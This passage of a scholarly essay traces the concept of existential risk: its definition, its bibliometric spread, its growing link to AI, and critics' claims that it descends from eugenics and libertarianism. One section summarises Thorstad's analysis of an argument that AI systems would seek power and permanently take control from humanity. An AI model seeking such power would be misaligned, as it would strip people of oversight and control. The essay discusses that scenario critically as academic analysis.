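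Their most practical complaint is that nobody has set thresholds for how much potential humanity must lose, how certain it must be that the loss is permanent, or how probable a disaster must be before it qualifies. Two researchers who agree on all the facts could therefore disagree about whether climate change is an existential risk and have no procedure for settling it. The difficulty was there from the start, as shown by Bostrom's separate treatment of a war between India and Pakistan and one between the United States and Russia.

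They are less convincing about representation. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of moral theories, including utilitarianism, that judge actions by their results. They also cite a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men. But they acknowledge that an unusual view may still be correct. The philosophers' survey counts against the definition only if people need to be consequentialists to accept it, and Parfit meant his case for protecting the future to persuade non-consequentialists too.

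Cremer and Kemp propose to divide the subject into four:

- **Extinction ethics** asks whether and why human extinction would be bad.
- **Existential ethics** asks which forms of society are good, now and in the distant future.
- **The study of catastrophic risks** asks what could cause a global catastrophe, and how likely it is.
- **The study of extinction risks** asks what could make human extinction more likely, including lesser catastrophes.

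With an engineered virus, for instance, biologists could estimate the chance that it would kill everyone, while philosophers independently discussed how much worse that would be than killing 99% of people. Existential ethics would cover whether a society without new technology has failed, and nobody would need to settle that before calculating how far the virus might spread.

### Does extinction matter without the lost future?

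Defenders of the wider definition reply that extinction matters because of the loss of potential. Without that loss, the last 1% of deaths in Parfit's comparison would make little difference, and extinction would hardly deserve its own name or field of research. The entry on astronomical waste quotes several writers who think extinction is bad because of the future that would be lost. One of them, Gwern Branwen, describes it as the loss of "literally astronomical amounts of utility".

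On this view, anyone who studies extinction but leaves out the eternal tyranny has lost sight of the reason for studying extinction.

There are other reasons to fear extinction. Cremer and Kemp cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who argues that extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and psychological trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of people from being born. Other philosophers value humanity's survival for its own sake, without wanting to maximize the number of future lives. People with any of these views can agree to prevent extinction, even if they disagree about stagnation or life in space.

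However, suffering and trauma don't explain why extinction would be so much worse than a disaster with a few survivors, who would also suffer, perhaps for longer. Someone who values humanity's survival for its own sake can explain the difference, but has then accepted part of the defenders' case, that something matters beyond the harm to people now alive.

The proposed separation works well for estimating probabilities but less well for deciding what to do, because a government with a limited budget may have to choose between reducing a small risk of extinction and a larger risk of permanent tyranny. Cremer and Kemp accept that the two kinds of work must sometimes be combined, such as when people judge whether a safety measure is itself too dangerous. Their example is Bostrom's 2019 suggestion that preventing some catastrophes might require surveillance of everybody, a system that an authoritarian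 state could take over. Weighing that danger against the danger of extinction requires some view about which futures are bad.

### Measuring the spread

By May 2021, Google Scholar listed 1,046 citations of Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers combined. Cremer and Kemp compare this with 24 for a 2018 paper that offered a different way of thinking about existential risk. The comparison is rough, as they say, because the 2018 paper had been out for much less time.

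Jehn and colleagues made a more systematic count. On 3 July 2024 they searched OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, for every document that mentioned either "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk", and found 3,437. They grouped the documents by bibliographic coupling, which treats two documents as similar if they cite many of the same works. Team members read the titles and abstracts in each group and discarded groups on other subjects, such as the risk that an illness poses to one patient. This left ten groups containing 1,105 documents, about a third of the total.

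The literature grew from around 10 documents a year in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, which at a steady rate would mean doubling in a little under three and a half years. The annual figures still include some irrelevant documents and some that mention the terms only in passing. Output dipped in 2020, when only the cluster on pandemics grew, and the team suspects that researchers had turned to COVID-19.

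AI was the largest topic, with climate change a close second. Other clusters included pandemics, food security, biotechnology and governance. Nuclear war, which had worried Russell, Schell and Sagan, had no separate cluster. Transhumanism formed its own cluster, and the team attributes its overlap with the field partly to the transhumanist connections of early researchers such as Bostrom. Most of the documents from 2000 to 2010 were about governance or basic concepts, and researchers later moved into more specific subjects.

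The field is still narrow in other ways. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom produced about 60% of the publications, and around three-quarters of authors were men, judging by their first names. The documents that scored highest on citations and OpenAlex's relevance measure were Bostrom's 2002 paper, *Global Catastrophic Risks* and *The Precipice*. *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book about AI, has more citations than any of them.

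As the term spread, it picked up other meanings. Only two documents in the climate cluster offered a definition of existential risk from climate change. One included threats to the survival and basic needs of an individual, a community or a single country. By that definition, rising seas are an existential risk to a low-lying island nation even if everyone else is safe. Bostrom would have called this a local terminal risk. The other used temperature alone, and put warming of more than 5°C in a class beyond "catastrophic".

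### "X-risk" and plain extinction

Word Spy's earliest example of "x-risk" is the headline "Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed", which appeared on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies on 8 September 2007. In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser used the term on LessWrong in a post about reducing the risk from AI. In 2014 Jaan Tallinn spoke to *The Chronicle of Higher Education* about the "X-risk ecosystem", meaning the organisations he was helping to fund. By 2015 the news site Vox was introducing "existential risks, or X-risks" to general readers in a report on a conference of effective altruists.

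As the term spread, people mostly dropped the part of Bostrom's definition that goes beyond extinction. Vox explained x-risks as dangers of human extinction, and Word Spy defines "x-risk" the same way. According to Cremer and Kemp, journalists have repeatedly misreported Ord's one-in-six estimate for existential catastrophe as the chance of extinction. Since his figure also covers permanent dystopia and collapse without recovery, his estimate for extinction alone must be lower.

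Effective altruists also write "existential risk" when they mean extinction. A post on their forum, *clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, gives examples and, following Ord, advises these writers to use "extinction" instead. That word is shorter, and readers already know it.

The term is also still used in a more general sense. Wiktionary's entry for *existential risk* first defines it as a risk that could destroy or permanently damage any entity, then gives the meaning "human extinction", which it credits to Bostrom. Its examples are a 2019 engineering magazine article on two crashes of Boeing 737 Max aircraft and a 2020 investment site article on the carmaker Tesla. A graph of how often the phrase appears in books would therefore combine uses about humanity with uses about companies.

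### How far the term now means AI

In 2012, Muehlhauser asked readers to suppose that AI was the most pressing existential risk, in a passage that Wiktionary quotes to illustrate "x-risk". He reasoned that reducing the risk from AI might reduce all the others, but not the other way round, and that it might also be the first to happen. Ord, too, thought AI would contribute more to existential risk over the next hundred years than anything else.

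In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement for researchers and company leaders to sign, asking governments and others to make "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority. The statement did not use the word "existential". This avoided any argument about humanity's potential, and people who had never heard of Bostrom could understand the wording.

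Even so, the philosopher David Thorstad cites the statement in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) as a call for more attention to "existential risks". Philosophers who write about AI still need the broader term. In the argument Thorstad examines, AI systems seek power and permanently take control from humanity. The last premise is that this "disempowerment" would be an existential catastrophe, which has to be stated separately because people might survive under the machines' control.

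Thorstad lists several ways to reject that premise. Someone might deny that creating happy people makes the world better, expect our descendants to suffer, or think that our posthuman replacements could be wiser and more numerous than we are. The last view resembles Torres's example of *Gedanken experimentus*. Thorstad accepts the premise for the sake of argument and disputes an earlier step, the claim that AI systems would seek so much power. But the disagreement about replacement, which began with Bostrom's definition, is now part of the argument about AI.

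In public debate, the term now usually comes up in connection with AI. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Sebastian Benthall (2026) complained in September that "AI X-risk" was in the news again. He took the wording of his title from the AI researcher Samuel Marks, and he asks which outcomes could be similarly bad. Bostrom had tried to answer that question in 2002 with his categories of crunches, shrieks and whimpers, but people who know the term only from AI news may never have heard of them.

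Benthall also finds it odd that these warnings cause alarm specifically about AI. If an AI system helped someone design a virus that killed everyone, the virus would be the direct danger, and better public health institutions would protect people from it no matter who designed it. The same goes for nuclear weapons. In Benthall's view, people who treat x-risk as a subject for AI specialists alone will overlook much of what is already known about preventing such disasters.

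Still, writers in 2026 do not use "x-risk" as a synonym for danger from AI. Benthall writes "AI X-risk" and Thorstad writes of existential risk from artificial intelligence, and neither would need to mention AI if the term already implied it. Among academics, climate change was close behind AI in Jehn and colleagues' count, although their data end in mid-2024.

Benthall's post also cites Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, who had said on the BBC that morning that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be "the apex intelligence" should ask a chicken. Benthall notes that this is a fear of domination rather than extinction. Chickens outnumber people and are in no danger of dying out. If humanity were in their position, it would have survived but lost its potential, a kind of disaster that Bostrom's definition includes and the 2023 statement leaves out.

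## The claim that the idea comes from eugenics

Some critics trace the idea of existential risk to eugenics, the programme of improving human heredity by influencing who has children or which genes those children carry. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883. Truthdig's *Longtermism and Eugenics* distinguishes "positive" eugenics, which encouraged people with supposedly desirable traits to have more children, from "negative" eugenics, which aimed to stop others from having any. California sterilised about 20,000 people between 1909 and the 1970s. The Nazis studied California's programme and sterilised more than 400,000 people, according to Truthdig's *A Short History of Eugenics*.

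Émile Torres, who identified as a longtermist until about 2019, wrote both articles and makes the strongest version of the claim. In Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* (2023), Torres calls longtermism "eugenics on steroids" and existential risk its most important concept. While editing this series, Torres and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru coined "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism (the belief that people will soon create a superhuman intelligence), cosmism (a close relative of Extropianism), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism.

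Gebru and Torres set out the theory in the journal *First Monday* in 2024, in a paper mainly about why companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, they argue that the values behind much of this race are rooted in Anglo-American eugenics. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, they describe the link as direct.

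Tyler Harper, a professor of environmental studies, makes a more limited claim in his 2021 essay on Moynihan's book *X-Risk*. He argues that eugenicists were preoccupied with human extinction and that people who study existential risk should face this history. He says he doesn't think of these researchers as villains, and he calls an earlier article by Torres about Bostrom "rather hyperbolic".

Put together, the critics' case rests on five premises:

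1. Eugenicists worried about human extinction and offered eugenics as a way to prevent it.
2. Transhumanism descends from these eugenicists, above all from the biologist Julian Huxley.
3. Bostrom developed the concept of existential risk among transhumanists.
4. His founding paper includes a eugenic worry, about "dysgenic" pressures.
5. He had expressed racist views five years before he introduced the concept.

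Bostrom's place among transhumanists is well documented, since he presented the idea at their conference and published it in their journal. The other premises need more checking.

### Eugenicists on the end of humanity

Harper finds several eugenicists who feared disaster. In 1909 the physician Caleb Saleeby declared that "eugenics is going to save the world". In *Daedalus* (1923), J. B. S. Haldane imagined a future in which babies grow outside the womb. Writing as if from that future, he said that civilisation would otherwise have collapsed because of "the greater fertility of the less desirable members of the population". Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern evolutionary genetics, asked in the title of a 1926 essay whether eugenics could solve the "Decay of Civilizations". In 1928 the doctor Charles Bond compared poor people he considered biologically feeble to cancer cells.

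Most of these men feared that civilisation would decline because the wrong people were having too many children. That fear is different from a fear of human extinction, and resembles the worry about degeneration that Moynihan finds among early evolutionists. But some wrote about the whole species. Julian Huxley warned in 1936 that unless people widely adopted eugenics, "Humanity will gradually destroy itself". The novelist Olaf Stapledon, whose fiction drew heavily on eugenics, said in a 1931 broadcast that accidents or catastrophes on Earth might "disinfect the earth of the microbe, man", though none of the dangers he mentioned there came from heredity.

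Eugenicists thought about extinction, but d'Holbach and Mary Shelley had written about it decades before Galton published his first book on eugenics, *Hereditary Genius*, in 1869.

Haldane is the critics' best example. Moynihan claims that Haldane and J. D. Bernal were the first to connect humanity's potential with the threats to it. If that is right, one of the two people who came closest to Bostrom's category of existential risk before the Second World War had been promoting eugenics a few years earlier.

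Harper complains that readers of *X-Risk* would never learn this, because the word "eugenics" does not appear in the book. He says Moynihan describes Haldane's eugenics as the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution". Moynihan also presents Haldane's artificial wombs as anticipating the feminism of Shulamith Firestone, without mentioning that Haldane wanted them for eugenics. Harper thinks the omission was deliberate, because Moynihan himself recommends "bioenhancement" near the end of the book.

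The omission matters because Haldane is so important in Moynihan's history. Haldane's idea of humanity's potential is hard to assess without knowing that he thought some people's children would ruin it. But the missing word doesn't show what Moynihan's motive was. Harper, who once spoke on a panel with him, found him thoughtful and modest and thought him unlikely to be part of "a malicious conspiracy". Moynihan also published his book 18 years after Bostrom's paper, so the omission isn't evidence of where Bostrom got the idea.

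### Julian Huxley

Julian Huxley was a British evolutionary biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO. In 1951 he sketched what he called a new religion for the future and named it "transhumanism". He published an essay under that title in 1957. In *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (2025), the historian of ideas Ingrid Dunér credits him with coining the word in English.

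Huxley also led the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. According to a University of Fribourg page, he told a symposium in 1962, "Our present civilization is becoming dysgenic." Forty years later, Bostrom used the same adjective in his list of existential risks.

Huxley supported eugenics but, as Harper notes, spoke out against the Nazi programme and against racial eugenics in general. According to Dunér, as early as 1926 Huxley called it a travesty to associate eugenics with "eugenic policemen". He later suggested that couples might use sperm from specially selected donors, which he called "pre-adoption". Dunér says Huxley's later eugenics was not based on race and did not necessarily involve coercion.

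Dunér finds several of Huxley's themes in the transhumanism of the 1970s to the 1990s. Both Huxley and the later transhumanists believed that evolution does not end with present-day humans, that people should consciously direct what comes next, and that greater intelligence is a large part of the goal. She also notices a similarity between Bostrom and the eugenicist Herbert Brewer. In 1935 Brewer suggested that parents would feel a deeper bond with a child conceived from a chosen donor. In 2003 Bostrom speculated that some parents might find it easier to love a child whom genetic enhancement had made bright, beautiful and healthy.

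The later transhumanists also differed greatly from Huxley. He thought about the species, while they wanted individuals to be free to change themselves and were far more interested in living forever. They could also imagine a future population of minds without biological bodies, which Huxley never did. Eugenics has little relevance to such minds, because they have no genes.

The later transhumanists seldom mentioned Huxley. Dunér thinks he helped make their way of thinking seem natural, but doesn't think he was solely responsible for the movement. She agrees with another historian that the broader cultural and technological trends would probably have taken the same course even if he had never coined the word "transhumanism".

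The lack of citations is weaker evidence against influence than it would normally be, since one common explanation is that transhumanists avoided citing their predecessors because eugenics had become disreputable. The critics are right that transhumanism has a eugenicist in its early history. It is harder to show how much of what Bostrom believed in 2001 came from Huxley, and how much from science fiction, computing or the nanotechnologists he knew.

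### The entry on "dysgenic" pressures

Bostrom discusses "dysgenic" pressures in four short paragraphs, and puts the word in quotation marks in the heading. He begins with the possibility that an advanced society needs a large enough share of "intellectually talented individuals". He then says that "in some places" people who achieve more intellectually seem to tend to have fewer children. If such selection continued for a very long time, he writes, humanity might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". He gives this species a mock Latin name, *homo philoprogenitus*, or "lover of many offspring".

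The rest of the entry gives reasons not to worry. IQ scores had risen dramatically over the previous century (the Flynn effect), although researchers had not settled whether this reflected real gains in important abilities. Genetic engineering would soon let parents choose genes associated with intellectual capacity, health and long life. Natural selection in humans is also so slow that other developments would make the issue "moot" long before it had any significant effect.

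Bostrom listed dysgenic pressures among the crunches, which he thought much less likely than bangs. They came third of the four causes of a crunch he named, after the exhaustion of resources and a world government that halts progress. He says elsewhere in the paper that his lists reflect rough relative probabilities, which implies that he thought dysgenic decline more likely than the fourth cause, "technological arrest". The ranking is odd because he had just called dysgenic decline too slow to matter.

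In the first Truthdig article, Torres quotes the two sentences about fertility and the new species without giving Bostrom's reasons for doubt alongside them. A reader could easily conclude that Bostrom considered the decline a serious threat. But Torres is right about the history of the word "dysgenic". Eugenicists used it constantly, and fears of dysgenic trends helped to motivate immigration restrictions, bans on interracial marriage and forced sterilisation. Bostrom does not mention this history.

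Torres also suspects that the entry is about race, since white people tended to have fewer children than other groups when Bostrom wrote it. The text doesn't mention race, and the correlation Bostrom describes could exist within a single ethnic group, for example if Swedish professors had fewer children than other Swedes. Bostrom cites two works on the Flynn effect but none for the claim about fertility, so the references don't show which studies he had in mind.

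A 2017 chapter by Bostrom and Sandberg gives Torres better evidence. In it, they repeat that IQ and fertility are negatively correlated in many modern societies, and cite three papers from the 1970s and 1980s. Race is part of the argument in one of these papers, which says that black people score lower than white people on vocabulary tests, and that earlier researchers missed the negative relationship partly because they left out non-white people. But a citation from 2017 doesn't show what Bostrom had read by 2001, and authors can cite a paper for one finding without accepting the rest.

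The entry contains some eugenics, in the broad sense of the word. One of Bostrom's reasons not to worry is the prospect of parents choosing their children's genes, which would be a way to improve heredity. Two others, rising scores and the slowness of evolution, have nothing to do with that. He rejects the prediction of decline, but he welcomes a technology that would achieve by other means what eugenicists wanted.

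Bostrom's appendix on the "hobbyists", computer-based minds that lose out because they spend resources on play, comes closer to eugenic reasoning. His remedy is "directed evolution", in which a single worldwide authority might, for example, tax the other minds to keep the hobbyists competitive. The argument resembles Fisher's in that the valuable types leave too few descendants and somebody has to intervene. But Bostrom was trying to protect play and consciousness rather than a race or a class, and he proposed to do it with taxes.

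### The 1996 email

Bostrom was a 23-year-old graduate student in London when he sent the email to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, during a discussion about offensive content and offensive ways of communicating. *Philosophy don apologises for racist email*, a report in the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell, quotes much of what he wrote. He said he had always liked an "uncompromisingly objective" way of speaking, and gave as an example the sentence "Blacks are more stupid than whites", which he wrote that he liked and thought was true.

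He denied disliking black people or thinking it fair to treat them badly. From what he had read, he thought they probably had a lower average IQ than humanity in general, though he said he might be wrong about the facts. He wrote that most people would hear the sentence as an expression of hatred, and illustrated this with a second sentence that contained a racial slur. He concluded that such bluntness might be well received on the list but was less effective elsewhere, and could lead to "some personal damage".

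Torres came across the email in 2022 and wrote to the other people in the discussion, one of whom confirmed that it was genuine. Torres also contacted Sandberg, who said it was probably authentic and apparently alerted Bostrom. On 9 January 2023, Bostrom published the message himself in *Apology for an Old Email*. He said he had heard that somebody was searching the archive for embarrassing material and that he wanted to "get ahead of this". Sandberg linked to the apology on Twitter two days later, according to *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's apology for an old email*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The Daily Beast ran the story as an exclusive.

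In the apology, Bostrom called the email disgusting and the slur repulsive. He said the message did not accurately represent his views "then or now", and that he had already apologised within 24 hours of sending it. He wrote that unequal access to education, nutrition and health care leads to unfair differences in social outcomes, sometimes including differences in cognitive capacity, and listed charities he had supported that work on such problems. He said the question of whether genes also contribute to differences between groups was outside his area of expertise, and that he would leave that debate to people with more relevant knowledge.

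That answer angered many readers. Torres wrote that no evidence supports such genetic differences, and concluded that Bostrom probably still believed what he had said in 1996. Gebru thought the apology and Sandberg's comments on Twitter were worse than the original email, because the two men had written them to prepare for publicity. Sandberg had said the email had become "significantly more offensive in the current cultural context". Several people who had been students in the 1990s replied that it would have been just as shocking then.

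Bostrom's critics were justified in saying that he had apologised for the email without saying that its central claim, about intelligence, was false. He could have withdrawn that claim in one sentence. The apology doesn't prove that he still held the view, because someone who declines to discuss a question may believe the claim, doubt it, or want to stay out of the argument.

Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy said on 13 January that it rejected "both the views themselves and the abhorrent language", and the university began an investigation. Deborah Ogunnoiki, a black student, told Cherwell that it felt as if the department was protecting Bostrom more than its black students. The university gave Bostrom its decision on 10 August 2023. In the excerpts he posted on the same page as his apology, the investigators wrote "we do not consider you to be a racist" and said they considered the apology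 sincere. Bostrom's institute closed the following April, but the faculty had frozen the institute's hiring in 2020, more than two years before the email became public.

The email is strong evidence of what Bostrom was willing to write in 1996, but much weaker evidence of where the idea of existential risk came from. Cherwell noted that the email did not appear to mention eugenics, and the passages that Cherwell and Torres quote don't mention extinction. Bostrom sent it about five years before his first known use of the term "existential risk". The email gives readers a reason to look closely at what he wrote about intelligence and fertility in 2002, as Torres did, but the 2002 entry itself contains no racial argument.

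### Does TESCREAL describe one movement?

If the TESCREAL theory is right that seven movements form a single tradition, and transhumanism has eugenic roots, then the other six may share those roots. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, argues that the label groups together people who disagree about almost everything. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that people who delay AI will be responsible for the deaths it could have prevented.

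Brennan admits that the label has some use. Yudkowsky and Andreessen both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will largely determine the future, and that our descendants should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, whom a medieval peasant would find very similar because both believe in elections and free speech. But Brennan thinks it is a mistake to treat everyone who accepts one of the seven beliefs as accepting the rest. For example, an effective altruist may worry about AI without wanting anyone to become posthuman.

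Brennan does not discuss the eugenics charge, and most of the article defends these movements against the claim that they are dangerous. But Brennan's argument weakens one step in the case, because a historian would have to show separately how a eugenic idea passed from transhumanism to each of the other movements. Gebru and Torres could reply that people can inherit an assumption without knowing where it came from, and Brennan agrees that many people in Silicon Valley share a worldview they hardly notice. Gebru and Torres would still need to show that the shared assumption is eugenic, since a belief that humanity should settle other planets, for instance, implies nothing about who should have children.

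Existential risk is also not one of the seven movements. Researchers who belong to none of them, such as the conservation biologists at Cambridge, study it too.

### Coercion and parental choice

Transhumanists usually reply that eugenics was wrong because governments forced it on people, often for racist reasons, whereas they want individuals to choose. The World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, mostly written by Bostrom, condemns the coercion and rejects the "racialist and classist assumptions" behind the old programmes. In his apology, Bostrom says he does not support eugenics "as the term is commonly understood". He favours wide parental choice in genetic screening and selection, including for some enhancements, and acknowledges that some bioethicists call this eugenics.

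Torres describes a 2014 paper in which Bostrom considers selecting embryos with genes associated with high intelligence, creating new embryos from their stem cells, and selecting again. The paper estimates that ten rounds might raise IQ by up to 130 points.

Critics answer that choice does not fully separate enhancement from past eugenics. Jaiswal (2025) reports that Gebru and Torres, in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, distinguish a first wave of eugenics from a second and doubt that the second has left the attitudes of the first behind. Historians give them some support. Dunér reports Alison Bashford's argument that eugenics worked through liberal forms of government as well as through the radical right. Diane Paul has pointed out that both sides of the enhancement debate concentrate on the most brutal state programmes and so overlook earlier projects much closer to present ones, such as Huxley's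 plan for sperm donors.

Private choices can also combine to change a society. Suppose every couple using a fertility clinic freely chooses an embryo without a gene for deafness. After a few generations there may be very few deaf people, fewer schools that teach sign language, and more pressure on later couples to choose the same way. Torres expects longtermist policies in general to make societies more uniform and more unequal, and argues that old and new eugenics are not so different in practice.

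A defender can accept all this and still point out that nobody in the clinic has lost the ability to have children, and that a couple who want a deaf child may have one. That difference would have been decisive for a woman whom California sterilised against her will. Dunér takes the similarities seriously but says it would be wrong to equate transhumanism with early twentieth-century eugenics.

This argument is mostly about whether enhancement is acceptable, rather than where the idea of existential risk came from. A voluntary programme can develop from a coercive one, so showing that a programme is voluntary doesn't disprove that origin. Proving the origin also wouldn't show that a couple at the clinic had done anything wrong.

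### People, themes, influence and logic

The personal links between eugenics and existential risk are through transhumanism. Bostrom was part of the transhumanist movement, which got its English name from Huxley, a president of the Eugenics Society. But Huxley died in 1975, when Bostrom was a small child, and the other eugenicists Harper quotes were of Huxley's generation or an earlier one. These facts show that Bostrom and the eugenicists shared a label and some hopes, but not that they had any direct contact.

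The themes overlap much more. Eugenicists and transhumanists both valued intelligence highly, thought about the distant future of the species, and wanted people to take charge of evolution. In the 2002 paper Bostrom recommends pursuing "intelligence augmentation" vigorously because smarter people might be better at reducing many risks, though he concedes in a note that it would also help the wicked. Torres gives later examples from people close to the field. Sandberg and Julian Savulescu took data linking IQ to poverty and crime from *The Bell Curve* (1994), by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued that dysgenic decline is real but probably too slow to be "apocalyptic". These examples show that some people around existential risk research remained interested in eugenic questions, but they can't establish where the concept came from because they date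 from after Bostrom published it.

The case for a eugenic origin is weakest on documented influence. Bostrom's 104 references include nothing by Galton, Fisher, Haldane or Julian Huxley. The only Huxley he cites is Aldous, for *Brave New World*. The state in that novel manufactures people in fixed castes, but Bostrom objects that it has halted progress, not that it controls reproduction. He relied on Leslie, Drexler and other contemporaries. The older arguments by Russell, Schell and Parfit did not depend on improving heredity.

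Bostrom might have absorbed eugenic ideas indirectly, from other transhumanists or from the science fiction they read. To show this, a historian could look for mentions of Haldane or Julian Huxley in his letters, drafts and postings from the 1990s. His 2005 essay "A History of Transhumanist Thought" is a source for what he later knew about them, but it was written too late to show what he knew when he defined the term.

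The concept does not logically depend on eugenics. Bostrom could have left out the entry on dysgenic pressures without changing his definition or the rest of his list. An engineered virus could kill everyone regardless of what anyone believes about inherited intelligence. Even the hope of becoming posthuman doesn't require controlling who has children, since he also imagined people getting there by copying their minds onto computers.

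Eugenic values could enter through the phrase about humanity's "potential." Someone who thinks our potential consists mainly of ever higher inherited intelligence could count a falling birth rate among graduates as the beginning of an existential catastrophe. But under the same definition, a permanent worldwide eugenic regime could be the catastrophe for someone who thinks our potential consists of a free and equal society.

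## Other claimed political and commercial sources

Besides eugenicists, people have proposed libertarians, socialists of the 1920s, Russian cosmists, nuclear strategists and AI companies as political ancestors of existential risk. These groups can't all explain the politics of the idea, because their aims conflicted. For example, J. B. S. Haldane hoped to abolish capitalism, while the Extropians wanted to keep the market and get rid of most other institutions.

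### Libertarians

The case for a libertarian origin rests on the people Bostrom associated with. Bell and Taillandier discuss some of them in *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), a history of transhumanist ideas about world order. They recount that Max More and Tom W. Bell started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and called their outlook a fusion of transhumanism and libertarianism. More drew on the novelist Ayn Rand and on Friedrich Hayek, the economist best known for arguing that markets use knowledge no planner could collect. More thought economic success reflected moral superiority. He disapproved even of libertarian parties, because he objected to all formal political organisations.

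Max More expected Earth to remain "statist" and hoped people would find freedom in space. Tom Bell proposed that they settle in the meantime on the high seas, "the last free place on Earth".

Bostrom read these writers. He cites an article by Robin Hanson from *Extropy*, and his source for the self-replicating robots was Eric Drexler, whom Bell and Taillandier count among the libertarian futurists. But Bostrom disagreed with the Extropians on almost every point about how to address the dangers.

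| Question | Most Extropians, around 1990 | Bostrom, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Who should provide defence? | Private companies | States, moving towards an international security system |
| Can markets coordinate people? | Yes, better than anything else | Not to reduce existential risk, which they will tend to neglect |
| What is wrong with national sovereignty? | States use it to coerce individuals | A state may use it as an excuse for endangering everyone else |
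| Who should pay for the common good? | Nobody, except by private contract | Ideally everyone, in fair shares |

For the idea of a global public good, he cites a non-libertarian source, a 1999 book that Inge Kaul edited for the United Nations Development Programme.

Bostrom thought national laws would not be enough. Even if most countries banned a destructive form of nanotechnology, the countries that went ahead would still endanger everyone. Responsible governments could offer to pay the others to sign a treaty, but the talks might fail because each country could hold out for more money, even if everybody would be better off with an agreement.

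Bostrom's argument for pre-emptive force starts from a scenario in which a leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of objects atom by atom. In this scenario, destructive robots are much easier to build than a defence against them, and designs for the robots may already be on the internet. Most of the research is public, so other laboratories will soon have assemblers too. Bostrom expects that a hate group or a lone psychopath would eventually release the robots and destroy the biosphere.

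He therefore wants states to restrict and thoroughly monitor the use of assemblers until a defence is ready. He says they should first try to persuade any country that refuses to join, then threaten it, and as a last resort attack it, even if it has attacked nobody. They should use no more force than they need, and might compensate its people, most of whom would bear little or no blame. But he says they should not wait for a demonstration of the danger, because the demonstration "might itself be the end".

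The weak point is the forecast. If the experts overestimated how easy the robots would be to build, the coalition would have started an unnecessary war, and Bostrom doesn't say who would check the experts' work before the attack.

One step in Bostrom's argument might appeal to libertarians, who commonly hold that force is legitimate only against an aggressor. He writes that a decision to develop the technology without enough regulation "must be interpreted as an act of aggression", and he may have chosen the word "aggression" with libertarians in mind. But diplomats use it too, and few Extropians would have wanted governments to apply it to laboratory research.

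He also shared some of their fear of government. Two of the disasters he described involve a repressive world regime that nobody can remove. Yet he recommended developing surveillance technology vigorously, because it would make regulations easier to enforce. In a note, he acknowledged that dictators could misuse it and endorsed the writer David Brin's proposal that citizens should be able to watch the agencies that watch them.

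Taillandier (2021), in *“Staring into the Singularity” and Other Posthuman Tales*, finds three liberal ideas about what will bring about a posthuman future: individuals' unlimited liberty to use technology on themselves, the market's ability to organise knowledge, and the rational adding up of everyone's interests over the long term. More's writings fit the first two well, while Bostrom's maxipok is closer to the third.

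Taillandier's essay *From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* traces libertarian, liberal and conservative visions of the posthuman, from hopes of revolutionary change, through gradual and ethical enhancement, to the reduction of existential risk "for the preservation of intelligence and civilization". On this account, concern with existential risk is part of a move away from the libertarian vision of boundless expansion.

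The break was visible by 1998, when Bostrom and others founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make room for other political views. In 2003 he wrote that the libertarian approach was less appropriate for reproduction than for other areas. He wanted governments to subsidise enhancements that were good for society and outlaw harmful ones. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* describes him as contradicting More's core tenets. His 2003 remark is milder, since it implies that a libertarian approach may suit other areas.

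Bell and Taillandier see a conservative side to Bostrom's later work. In 2020 he and two colleagues argued that anyone who dislikes sudden shifts of wealth and power has a reason to want continuity as AI develops. The historians conclude that such a future would reproduce the present international order. That is a fair reading of the later papers, but it fits the 2002 paper less well. There he wanted countries to give up "seeking national security through unilateral strength" and would have let a coalition invade those that refused to regulate a technology, which would substantially change that order.

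Libertarians therefore influenced which technologies Bostrom worried about. There is little sign that they influenced his definition of existential risk, and he rejected most of their ideas for dealing with the dangers.

### Socialists between the wars

Bell and Taillandier begin their history with Haldane and J. D. Bernal, whose work they call foundational for modern transhumanism. Haldane came back from the First World War a socialist. Bernal, a pioneer in the study of crystals, was a Marxist who saw the Soviet Union as a model of scientific planning. Both thought humanity could not transform itself without abolishing capitalism.

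Parts of their case resemble Bostrom's. Haldane warned that modern weapons had turned nationalism into "a world-devouring conflagration", and that humanity had to "adjust its morality to its powers" to survive. He hoped for a world government, while Bernal expected an "aristocracy of scientific intelligence" to lead the way. Bostrom's single world authority is similar, though he said it could contain many independent groups.

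Haldane's essay "The Last Judgment" (1927) is a story about an existential risk. Five million years from now, people live for three thousand years each and spend their time on friendship, music and art. Their search for new energy sources begins to threaten the climate and the stability of the Earth. Most of them are complacent, but a few explore space and eventually reach Venus, where their descendants tell the story.

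Under Bostrom's definition, the loss of the Earth in this story need not be an existential catastrophe, because intelligent life from Earth survives on Venus. Whether it is one depends on how we judge the survivors, who have merged into a telepathic "super-organism" and no longer regard the individual as an end in itself. Haldane presented this as limitless progress. A liberal applying the same definition might call it a shriek, a posthuman future in which most of what was worth having is gone, and the disagreement could be only about politics.

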